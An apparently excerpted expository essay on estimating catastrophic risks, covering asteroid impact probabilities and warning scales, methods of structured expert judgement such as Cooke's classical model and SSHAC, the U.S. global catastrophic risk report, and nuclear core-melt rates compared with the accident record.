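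The three systems did not always agree. On 8 January Sentry's probability was five times Aegis's, mainly because the analysts had made different judgements about how to weight the same measurements and what to assume about timing errors. The teams met, asked observers about doubtful data and had some images measured again, but each kept its own method. By 27 January their results lay between 1.1% and 1.4%. Reactor owners' and the NRC's estimates for the same event could differ eightfold, and they had no such stream of new data to narrow the gap.

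### The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers rate possible impacts on two scales. The Torino scale, meant for the public, runs from 0 to 10 in whole numbers and combines the probability of an impact with its energy. Level 0 means the chance is negligible or the object is too small to matter, and level 1 is a routine discovery with "no cause for public attention or public concern", in the words of *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*. Levels 2 to 4 merit attention by astronomers, levels 5 to 7 are threats, and levels 8 to 10 are certain collisions. Levels 2 to 4 used to be described as "meriting concern". According to *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, the new wording emphasises that further tracking usually brings the rating down to zero.

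Two or three asteroids a year now reach level 1. 2024 YR4 reached level 3, and only Apophis, which is more than 300 metres across, has gone higher. Apophis reached level 4 in December 2004, when its chance of hitting Earth in 2029 peaked at 2.7%. Within days, astronomers found it in images from the previous March and ruled out the 2029 impact.

Specialists also use the Palermo scale, which Chesley and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the risk posed by potential Earth impacts*, introduced. It compares one possible impact with the background risk, meaning the chance that any object of at least the same energy hits Earth over the same period:

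P = log₁₀ [p / (f × T)], where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8) per year

Here p is the impact probability, T the number of years until the possible impact, f the background frequency, and E the energy in megatons of TNT. A value of 0 means the asteroid is as threatening as the background, −2 means 1% as threatening, and +2 means 100 times as threatening. If the value is above −2, the three teams check one another's results before publishing.

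For 2024 YR4 at its peak, the calculation runs as follows:

- Impact probability: p = 0.031
- Time from 18 February 2025 to 22 December 2032: T = 7.84 years
- Energy: E ≈ 7.7 megatons, assuming a stony asteroid 54 metres across (close to the working estimate at the time), with a density of 2,600 kg per cubic metre and an impact speed of 17.3 km per second
- Background frequency: f = 0.03 × 7.7^(−0.8) = 0.00586 per year
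- Background chance over the period: 0.00586 × 7.84 = 0.0459
- Palermo value: P = log₁₀ (0.031 / 0.0459) = −0.17

This matches the maximum that Farnocchia and colleagues give, and it means the risk from 2024 YR4 was about 70% of the background risk. The result depends on the asteroid's size, which astronomers then knew only to be between 40 and 90 metres. The same calculation gives −0.49 for 40 metres and +0.36 for 90 metres.

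The background frequency is a bigger problem. The formula implies an impact of this energy or more about every 170 years, but more recent population models imply that objects of this size hit only about once every 5,000 years. With the newer rate, the Palermo value would have been +1.3, or 20 times the background. The official scale rated the most worrying asteroid in two decades as less of a threat than the background because its formula relied on an old population estimate about 30 times too high. Palermo values can still help astronomers rank asteroids of similar size, but for small ones the comparison with the background is badly out of date.

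### The 1% warning rule

In 2014, NASA had no official procedure for announcing a possible asteroid impact. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025) describes the procedure the agency has since adopted. If an object more than 10 metres across has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth, the planetary defence office prepares messages that NASA officials send to the White House, Congress and other agencies.

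Two international groups endorsed by a United Nations committee have their own procedure. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, links observers and orbit specialists and had more than 70 signatories by May 2025. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which ESA chairs, brings together space agencies to recommend how to deflect an asteroid. Koschny, Fast and Kofler (2024) write in *About the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)* that IAWN sends its warnings to this group and to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which passes them to all member countries. They say the warning rule covers possible impacts within 20 years, whereas Farnocchia and colleagues say 50. The possible impact of 2024 YR4 was less than eight years away, within both limits.

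IAWN issued its first formal warning on 29 January 2025, two days after the impact probability passed 1% in all three systems. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a probability of 1.3% and listed regions that might be hit, including northern South America and Africa. A new US administration had taken office nine days earlier. Borzych reports that the administration's staff did not know the notification procedure and that NASA had some trouble finding the right people to tell. The fires around Los Angeles had also forced the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to shut down its servers that month. One of the laboratory's specialists kept working on the orbit from Idaho, and the two European systems provided a backup.

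A 1% threshold makes false alarms almost inevitable, since about 99 in 100 warnings issued at exactly that level would be for asteroids that miss. This seems reasonable when a deflection mission could take years to prepare. More strangely, the threshold is the same for all asteroids above 10 metres, so a 12-metre asteroid with a 1% chance of impact would meet it, while a 300-metre one with a 0.9% chance would not.

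The warning also helped astronomers get the measurements they needed. The asteroid was fading as it moved away, and by mid-February only large telescopes could see it. IAWN had observers share their schedules to avoid duplicating work while keeping enough overlap to check the results. In all, 63 stations contributed 504 observations.

### Exercises and the DART test

NASA and FEMA have held five tabletop exercises since 2013, in which officials from several agencies work through an invented asteroid threat. The first led to a permanent interagency working group. Scientists run similar exercises at the international Planetary Defense Conference. In 2021 they imagined an object that might hit anywhere on Earth in about six months. *When It Strikes, Are We Ready?* recounts how ten professionals who normally deal with disasters such as floods and earthquakes criticised the response.

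These exercises generally assume that astronomers will find the object and compute its orbit correctly. Farnocchia and colleagues say the 2024 YR4 alert was valuable partly because it tested that assumption with real data, including observations that turned out to have problems. The alert did not test evacuation or deflection, because the threat disappeared before anyone had to decide on either.

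NASA tested one way of deflecting an asteroid in September 2022, when its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. The crash shortened Dimorphos's nearly 12-hour orbit by about 33 minutes, according to the ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026). ESA's Hera spacecraft reached the pair in November 2026, and its first images show that a stadium-sized crater has flattened one face of Dimorphos, while other areas look unchanged.

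DART is good evidence that a spacecraft can hit a small asteroid and measurably change its motion. It is weaker evidence about how far another asteroid would move, since that probably depends on what the asteroid is made of and how loosely it holds together. Nobody has yet tried the alternatives, such as a nuclear explosion or the slow gravitational pull of a nearby spacecraft, on a real asteroid.

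### The unfinished survey

Deflection is possible only if astronomers find the asteroid early enough. In 2005 Congress set NASA the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. NASA had found an estimated 24% by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025. At that pace, about two percentage points a year, the share would be roughly 48% at the end of 2026 and would not reach 90% until the late 2040s. Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society, a space exploration advocacy group, told ABC News that NASA missed the goal mainly for lack of sufficiently sensitive telescopes (*Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress*, 2026).

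According to the ESA NEO Coordination Centre, astronomers knew of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes by December 2026, and 2,221 of them had some chance, usually tiny, of hitting Earth. Astronomers had discovered a few hundred fewer that year than in 2025.

NASA hopes to speed up the survey mainly with NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat. It should find asteroids that reflect little sunlight, and some that approach from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground can hardly look. After funding delays, NASA has committed to launching it by June 2028. NASA (2026) announced in October that the spacecraft's sunshade was ready. The mission must find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 metres within five years, and it aims for 90% within twelve. If it launches in mid-2028 and stays on schedule, it will reach 90% around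 2040, two decades after the original deadline.

Smaller asteroids can still arrive with almost no warning. Astronomers found 2019 OK, which is at least 60 metres across, on the day it passed Earth well inside the Moon's orbit. They found 2020 LD, which may be as large as 200 metres, only after it had gone by.

More discoveries will also mean more possible impacts to check. Borzych expects NEO Surveyor and the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory to find about ten times as many objects as current telescopes do. Many will be small and will soon fade from view. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that there may then be too few follow-up observations, so some possible impacts could remain unresolved for years.

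Radar would help because it measures an asteroid's distance and speed very precisely. Farnocchia and colleagues calculate that radar observations within a week of discovery would have ruled out the 2024 YR4 impact almost immediately, instead of after two months. But the Goldstone radar in California could have detected the asteroid only until about 29 December, before it stood out as a risk, and the more powerful Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico had collapsed in 2020. The ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) listed Goldstone's main 70-metre antenna as under maintenance.

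### Why asteroids are unusually easy to analyse

The physics of an orbit is simple and does not change. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope found 2024 YR4 half a standard deviation from its predicted position, although nobody had seen it for about nine months. De Wit and colleagues predicted its path to 2032 using gravity alone. The push an asteroid gets as it radiates away the Sun's heat would add about 5% to the uncertainty. The new data ruled out any impact on Earth for the next century. They also ruled out a collision with the Moon, which had previously had a 4.3% chance. A reactor is much harder to forecast because its equipment ages, its staff change and its owner modifies it.

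An asteroid also has no intentions, so it cannot look for gaps in the telescope network or respond to a failed deflection by trying something else, as a terrorist planning a biological attack could. People might still misuse the defences. *Responsibility to defend Earth as a core principle* points out that deflection technology may have military uses and that no international arrangement can reliably stop a powerful country from launching a mission alone. That risk affects decisions about deflection much more than it affects the impact forecast.

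Astronomers can also estimate how many asteroids they have yet to find by surveying part of the sky, counting the asteroids there and working out the total. This is how NASA can say that it has found 45% of the larger ones. Reactor analysts cannot say what percentage of accident sequences is missing from a fault tree. The asteroid totals are still estimates, and they can be wrong by a large factor, as with the outdated population model behind the Palermo scale.

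Asteroids a few metres across hit Earth about once a year, usually harmlessly, and astronomers have tracked several, such as 2022 WJ1, before they arrived. The same laws of motion govern a 300-metre asteroid, so these small impacts can test the method used to predict rare, disastrous ones.

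## Expert judgement and how it has been tested

Astronomers can test their method on asteroids too small to do harm, but few other hazards have harmless versions. Agencies often need specialists' judgement when data are sparse or do not apply, or when a problem is too complex to model accurately, according to *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024). Researchers have tested the judgement of hundreds of experts.

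### How an elicitation runs

The analysts start by choosing experts who disagree about the subject, because a panel drawn from one school of thought will probably understate the uncertainty. They then write questions that a measurement could, in principle, settle. For example, they ask "How many people would be in hospital 30 days after someone released a kilogram of this agent in this city?" rather than "How bad would an attack be?", which is too vague.

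Next, the analysts train the experts. Most people give ranges that are too narrow and stay too close to the first number they think of, a habit called anchoring, so the analysts explain these errors and let the experts practise. Each expert then answers alone, usually with three numbers. For the hospital question, an expert might say 200, 1,000 and 6,000, meaning a 5% chance that the true figure is below 200, a 50% chance that it is below 1,000, and a 95% chance that it is below 6,000.

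Experts can discuss the questions before or after they answer them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, note that private interviews let an analyst probe an expert's reasoning, while group meetings are faster but engage each expert less. A confident speaker can also sway a meeting, so on many panels the experts discuss the evidence together but give their numbers separately.

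The last step is to combine the experts' answers. Some panels agree on a single answer with the help of a facilitator. In others, an analyst calculates a combined answer from the individual ones. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) reviewed clinical-trial panels and found that the analyst usually gave every expert equal weight.

Even a simple average of experts' estimates can mislead. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, a range that is just as narrow but that neither expert believes. The analyst should average the probabilities instead, which spreads the answer across both ranges. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The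 true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to give more weight to experts with better judgement. Each expert answers the real questions and about ten test questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* sets out two scores for the experts' performance.

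The accuracy score measures calibration. An expert's three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analyst compares these shares (pᵢ) with the actual shares (sᵢ) over N questions:

statistic = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get a statistic at least as large as the one this expert got. Analysts look it up in a table of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means chance is a poor explanation for the expert's errors.

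The information score measures how concentrated an expert's answers are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over the range of plausible values. Halving the width of an expert's ranges roughly doubles the score. The expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score multiplied by their information score.

Here are two invented experts who have answered ten test questions. Expert B's ranges are about half as wide as Expert A's.

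| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% figure | 1 | 2 |
| Between the 5% and middle figures | 4 | 3 |
| Between the middle and 95% figures | 5 | 3 |
| Above the 95% figure | 0 | 2 |
| Statistic | 1.50 | 6.22 |
| Accuracy score | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy × information | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Weight | 77% | 23% |

Expert B is more precise but too confident, since four of the ten correct answers fell outside B's ranges when only one should have. Suppose the real question is whether the pressure in a damaged reactor would exceed what the containment building can withstand. A's answer implies a 10% chance and B's implies 1%. Equal weights give 5.5%, while Cooke's weights give 0.77 × 10% + 0.23 × 1% = 7.9%.

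The full method also has a cut-off, a minimum accuracy score below which experts get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose combined answer scores best on the test questions. The cut-off and the weighting formula are together meant to ensure that experts do best in the long run by stating what they really believe. However, the cut-off can also leave most of a panel with no weight. In 12 of the 33 panels in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), the most commonly used version of the method gave the same result as relying on one expert.

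### The NUREG-1150 panels

Critics had complained that the Reactor Safety Study understated its uncertainty. In NUREG-1150, its study of five reactors, the NRC used a new procedure for expert judgement on the issues likely to contribute most to the risk at the plants. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*, this procedure made a comprehensive uncertainty analysis possible. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, list its principles, which include choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them to avoid common biases and documenting the results fully.

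The experts heard and discussed the evidence, but gave their probabilities individually. The analysts then averaged these with equal weights, which kept minority views in the result and required no test questions. However, this gave badly calibrated experts as much influence as well-calibrated ones, and left the NRC with no measure of each expert's calibration.

### The SSHAC procedure for earthquakes

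In the 1980s, two major studies of the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results. The NRC, the Department of Energy and an industry research institute asked the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better process. According to NRC (2011), the committee blamed the disagreement on procedure more than on science. It published its guidance in 1997.

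The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes four levels of study, from a simple review to a large project with many specialists. In a Level 3 study, a technical team holds three workshops. One covers the important issues and the available data, another compares competing models, and the last gives the team feedback on its preliminary results. Outside specialists supply data and argue for their own models, but the team decides how much weight each model deserves. Independent reviewers follow the work throughout and must write a closing letter before the review is complete.

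The procedure aims to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the uncertainty around it, and the range is its outer limits. The original procedure was closer to an opinion survey. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2007) quotes a passage from the 1997 guidance about an outlier on a panel of five. The passage says the analyst might give this person a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 to represent the wider scientific community. The 2018 guidance is stricter about evidence and tells the team to remove indefensible models rather than keep them at a low weight for the sake of inclusiveness.

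After the Fukushima accident, the NRC asked the owners of all operating American reactors for new information about their sites, and the owners used Level 3 studies to re-evaluate the earthquake hazard. Teams in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan have also used the procedure. Such wide use is good evidence that regulators find the results acceptable, but two teams that follow the same procedure could agree with each other and both be wrong. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove a SSHAC study has captured the right range, and adds that such a test would make the study unnecessary. The second point goes too far, because test questions could still show whether the team's members tend to give ranges that are too narrow, even if they could not verify the final hazard estimate.

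### Tests of performance weighting

Cooke's method is the only one of these designs with a large public record of scores. Cooke and Goossens described 45 panels, on subjects from reactor accidents to volcanoes, and later researchers added dozens more. Performance weights nearly always outscore equal weights when analysts test them on the same questions used to set the weights, as they did in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels. In a fairer test, analysts use some of the questions to set the weights and score the combined answer on the rest.

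Robert Clemen, an early critic, tried this in 2008 by removing one question at a time, and Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended the exercise. Cooke split the questions in half. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split, and the two most recent studies used every split that put about 80% of the questions in the first group.

| Year | Panels | Questions held back for the test | Performance weights beat equal weights |
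|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 (Clemen) | 14 | One at a time | In 9 of 14 panels |
| 2008 (Cooke) | 13 | Half, in both directions | In 20 of 26 tests |
| 2009 (Lin and Cheng) | 40 | One at a time | No significant difference |
| 2014 (Eggstaff) | 62 | Every possible split | In 45 of 62 panels |
| 2017 | 33 | About 20% | In 26 of 33 panels |
| 2020 | 49 | About 20% | In 42 of 49 panels |

Performance weights score worst in tests that remove one question at a time, and Colson and Cooke show why these tests are unfair to them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, the experts get equal weight, and their combined forecast for heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, five heads and four tails remain, and the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast then gives tails, the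 result that was removed, only a 32% chance. Each removal shifts weight towards the expert who did worst on the removed question.

These six studies share many panels, and the 49 panels include the earlier 33, so the studies should not be counted as separate confirmations. Cooke also has a stake in the outcome. Still, if the two methods were equally good, 42 wins out of 49 would happen by luck less than once in a million times.

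The advantage of performance weights over equal weights depends on the scoring rule, which multiplies accuracy by information. Performance weights score higher mainly because they give narrower ranges. In the 49 panels, the average accuracy score on held-back questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, where 0.5 is ideal. Most users would accept this small loss of accuracy for a much more precise answer. An office that worries mainly about surprises might not, because a range that is slightly too narrow is most likely to leave out the extreme outcomes.

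The weights also matter less than the way analysts ask the question. Cooke and colleagues compared three single-number forecasts. The simple average of the experts' middle estimates had errors about 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted forecast. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights reduced that ratio to about 1.13. The comparison also seems to favour performance weights, because it appears to use the same questions to set and test them. An agency with little time could therefore get much of the benefit of performance weighting by asking experts for ranges and combining the full distributions with equal weights.

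### How much ten questions can show

In 2015, Bolger and Rowe made the best-known attack on weighting experts unequally. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), they argued that ten test questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke objected in his reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform.

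Cooke and colleagues later used those data to test whether differences between experts are just noise. They randomly shuffled the answers in each of the 49 panels among its members 1,000 times. If some experts are better than others, the real panel should contain more extreme scores than the shuffled ones. In 20 panels, average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, whereas chance alone would produce two or three such panels. The researchers estimate that the differences could be pure noise in about a fifth of panels.

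Some experts are better at this than others, but Bolger and Rowe have a point about individual panels, whose weights can be unstable. In the worked example, if one of the two answers above B's top figure had fallen just below it, B's accuracy score would have risen from 0.10 to 0.31, B's weight would have risen from 23% to 48%, and the combined answer would have dropped from 7.9% to 5.7%. Real panels can be even less stable. One on melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. When researchers recalculated the weights from different sets of 13 questions, only eight experts ever received any weight, and seven of those ranged from none of the weight to all of it. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general but do not validate any particular set of weights.

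Related questions make the problem worse. The accuracy score is calculated as if each test question were independent evidence, but analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years, so one unexpected event, such as a recession, can push many answers the same way. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts who faced related questions. A test that should have rejected 5% of them rejected up to 68%. In three real panels on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 questions contained about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the ten questions in the worked example were worth only five, B's weight would be about 47%.

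About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 panels failed the usual 5% test of calibration. Some may have failed through bad luck on related questions. Even so, the share is high enough that an agency should be wary of any expert's range until it has compared that person's earlier ranges with the actual outcomes.

### From test questions to events nobody has seen

Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers can rarely check experts' answers to the real questions, because agencies turn to experts when they cannot observe the quantity. The record of 42 wins in 49 therefore covers only test questions. Applying it to the real questions requires assuming that people who are good at answering test questions are also good at answering real ones.

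Experts' performance on test questions is a fairly safe guide to their performance on the real questions when the two are closely related. Toxicologists don't poison people to measure a lethal dose, but they have measured lethal doses in other species, and a specialist who predicts those well probably has useful knowledge about humans. Cooke and Goossens warn that this relationship can easily fail. Studies suggest that scores on general-knowledge questions do not predict how well experts do in their own field. If analysts cannot find relevant test questions, Cooke and Goossens advise them to give up performance weights and settle for a survey of opinion or a balance of interests.

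Expert judgements about rare events are also hard to test. Ten test questions can show whether an expert's 90% ranges are too narrow, but they provide almost no evidence about whether events the expert calls 1 in 10,000 happen that often. Even with a thousand such forecasts, the chance of seeing no events would be about 90% if the expert were right and about 37% if the true probability were ten times higher. Breaking the disaster into parts also helps here, because experts can estimate quantities such as the pressure at which a containment building fails, and analysts can then use a fault tree or event tree to calculate the small probability.

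### Nuclear waste over 10,000 years

Some of the longest-range official forecasts concern buried nuclear waste. No experiment can run for as long as a repository has to last, so the NRC issued guidance on expert elicitation for its high-level waste programme in 1996, a year before the SSHAC report.

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico stores plutonium-contaminated waste from the American weapons programme in a bed of salt about 650 metres underground. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires the Department of Energy to estimate how much radioactive material could escape over 10,000 years. The rules set a release limit that depends on the amount of waste in the repository, and then two probability limits:

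- The chance of exceeding the release limit must be less than 1 in 10.
- The chance of exceeding ten times the release limit must be less than 1 in 1,000.

These are two points on the kind of risk curve that Kaplan and Garrick recommended. Analysts may ignore any event with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance over the whole period, or about 1 in 100 million per year.

Salt slowly closes around the waste and lets very little water through, so the most likely cause of a large release is someone drilling into the repository by accident. The area has oil, gas and potash, and a driller thousands of years from now may not know the repository exists. The risk therefore depends largely on what future societies will know and want.

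Around 1990, Sandia National Laboratories, which ran the calculations for the Department of Energy, asked 16 experts from fields including physics, law, history and sociology to describe possible future societies and estimate how often people in them might disturb the site. The experts worked in four teams. Another 13 experts, in two teams, then designed warning markers and estimated how long these would last and whether people would understand them.

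The panels identified ways people might disturb the site that engineers could easily have missed, but nobody could score the probabilities the panels gave. Even a historian who knows a great deal about how past societies lost knowledge can't be tested on questions about the year 9000, or on any close substitute. By Cooke and Goossens's standard, these estimates could only count as a survey of informed opinion.

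In 1996 the EPA largely replaced the question with an assumption, telling the Department of Energy to suppose that people would keep drilling at the surrounding Delaware Basin's average rate for the past 100 years. The department calculated about 47 deep boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years, enough for several to pass through the waste. It also asked to assume less drilling in the early centuries because the markers would deter it, but the EPA refused. The EPA certified the repository on this basis in 1998.

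The EPA's assumption that people will drill for oil at a constant rate until the year 12000 is not a realistic forecast, but anyone can check it against drilling records and critics can dispute it openly. For a question with no real experts, an explicit assumption seems better than a probability whose precision comes only from the procedure that produced it. However, the final figures then describe the repository's safety under the EPA's scenario, which may differ greatly from its safety in the actual future.

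### Congress asks about every catastrophe

The 2022 law on global catastrophic risk, in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, requires judgements across a much wider field. The report due every ten years must include expert estimates of the total risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years. It must also cover the most worrying threats individually, forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next decade, and explain what limits the government's ability to assess it.

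Congress requires the report to give separate likelihoods and consequences for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible". It made no such exception for the 30-year total, although that total is harder to estimate because it depends on all the individual threats and on how they overlap.

The first report was due in December 2023, but the Department of Homeland Security published it at the end of October 2024, going by the date in Pielke (2024), *Global Existential Risks*. RAND wrote the report and described the causes and uncertainties of all six hazards, including AI, and whether each risk was likely to change over the next decade, but it did not give a likelihood for every hazard.

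The recommendations help to explain this caution. RAND's *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, a summary of the report, lists five. RAND recommended making risk assessment a regular part of managing these threats, expanding international cooperation, and setting up a coordinated federal research programme to reduce the uncertainty. It also recommended detailed plans where the assessments have "adequate evidence" behind them, and advised the government to adapt its planning to the uncertainties that are "irresolvable". Robert Lempert, who co-wrote the report, is known for methods that look for policies that work tolerably well across many possible futures, without first requiring agreement on how likely each one is.

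Congress has to divide a budget among hazards, which is hard to do if some have a probability and others have only a description. Officials will compare them anyway, using private guesses that nobody can examine. Publishing experts' ranges, with their reasons, would at least open those guesses to criticism.

This is a good argument for publishing separate estimates but a weak one for the 30-year total. Suppose experts agree that one hazard has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe in that time, while their estimates for another range from 0.1% to 10%. The total also ranges from about 0.1% to 10%, so the careful work on the first hazard makes almost no difference to it. A single headline figure would show neither the agreement about the first hazard nor the disagreement about the second.

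The law does not require another report until December 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes, whose risk hardly changes in that time, but it is far too long for AI.

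## Risk estimates compared with the accident record

An expert's very small probabilities can be checked against a long enough accident record, but not with test questions. The world's power reactors have run for more than 19,000 reactor-years (each is one reactor operating for one year), and the Space Shuttle flew 135 times. Both records are long enough to roughly check engineers' risk estimates.

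### Predicted and actual core melts

WASH-1400, the NRC's 1975 study, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) collects some later estimates. The average in NUREG-1150, the five-plant study of 1990, was 1 in 11,000, mainly because the estimated risk at one plant, Zion in Illinois, was much higher than at the rest. A 2008 industry report gave 1 in 50,000 for American reactors. Companies selling new designs claim far lower risks. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives Areva's figure for its EPR reactor as about 1 in 1.4 million and Westinghouse's for its AP1000 as about 1 in 2 million.

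Reactors melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's rate, that much operation would produce 0.75 accidents on average. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) point out in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that three accidents is four times that number. If WASH-1400's rate had been right for all these reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%.

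The estimate was therefore probably too low, but the evidence against it is weaker than it looks. WASH-1400 also gave an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300, and three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000, is within that bound. The study covered only American reactors cooled by ordinary water, and Chernobyl had a very different design. American power reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt, at Three Mile Island, leaving aside a demonstration reactor in Michigan that partly melted in 1966. WASH-1400's central estimate implies a 22% chance of at least one melt in that time, so the American record is only weak evidence against it.

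### Which accidents count

There is no official public list of core melts. Countries report accidents to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the reports stay public for only 12 months, according to *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018). Researchers have to compile their own lists, and their totals differ.

| Study | Accidents included | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
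|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | The three best-known accidents | 3 | About 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting | Power reactors, with Fukushima as one accident | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Raju | Commercial reactors, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 |
| Raju | Commercial reactors, with Fukushima as three accidents | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | Commercial and experimental reactors, with Fukushima as one accident | 10 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,450 |

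The lists agree on little beyond the three famous accidents. The fourth accident on Rose and Sweeting's list, at Chapelcross in Scotland in 1967, is missing from Raju's. Raju instead includes two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France, one of which melted 50 kg of fuel, and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's rate is probably too high, because their reactor-years come from a database of power reactors that leaves out much of experimental reactors' operating time.

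A broader definition of an accident changes the estimate even more. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) uses the international seven-level scale of nuclear events. In five randomly chosen years, the chance of at least one accident somewhere in the world was 14% for level 7 alone, but 67% for level 4 and above.

Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because each of the three melted reactors also contributed its own years of operation to the total. Rose and Sweeting count it as one because a single tsunami caused all three melts. Counting three is better for estimating the chance that a particular reactor melts, and counting one is better for estimating how often the world will face a nuclear emergency. Either way, three melts with a shared cause are much weaker evidence than three independent ones, and the stated uncertainty should reflect that.

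### How little a short record proves

Suppose a country has had one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years, roughly the American record. The obvious estimate is 1 in 5,000, but luck plays a large part in a single event. To get a 95% confidence range, analysts look for the lowest and highest rates that could reasonably have produced this record. They assume that accidents are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. If μ is the average number of melts to expect in 5,000 reactor-years:

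- At the lowest rate, one or more melts would have only a 2.5% chance. So 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, which gives μ = 0.0253 and a rate of about 5 in a million per reactor-year.
- At the highest rate, one melt or none would have only a 2.5% chance. So e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, which gives μ = 5.57 and a rate of about 1 in 900.

The top of this range is 220 times the bottom. WASH-1400's estimate is well inside it, but an estimate twenty times higher would be too. A few more accidents narrow the range considerably. With four melts in 14,766 reactor-years, Rose and Sweeting get a range from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548, which excludes WASH-1400's 1 in 20,000.

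A simpler rule applies to a record with no accidents. If the chance of an accident in each trial is p, the chance of none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so a clean record of n trials is compatible with an accident rate of up to about 3/n per trial.

India's reactors had run for 394 reactor-years without a major accident when Raju wrote, and the prime minister had called their safety record "impeccable". By this rule, the true rate could still have been as high as one major accident in 131 reactor-years. WASH-1400 also put too much weight on a short record. It described as significant the fact that similar reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, but that record allowed a rate of up to one melt in 67 reactor-years, which is 300 times the study's own estimate. To confirm Areva's figure for the EPR in this way, 400 reactors would have to run for more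 than 10,000 years without a core melt.

A single accident can also dramatically change a short record. Concorde had no fatal crashes before July 2000, but it had made relatively few flights. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* recounts how one crash turned it from statistically the safest airliner into the most dangerous.

### Old reactors and new ones

All these rates are calculated as if a British reactor in 1967 and a Japanese one in 2011 were equally likely to melt down. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tested how much this assumption matters by fitting four models to the same ten accidents. They fitted each model with and without Fukushima.

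| Assumption | Rate without Fukushima | Rate with Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| The rate never changes | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 |
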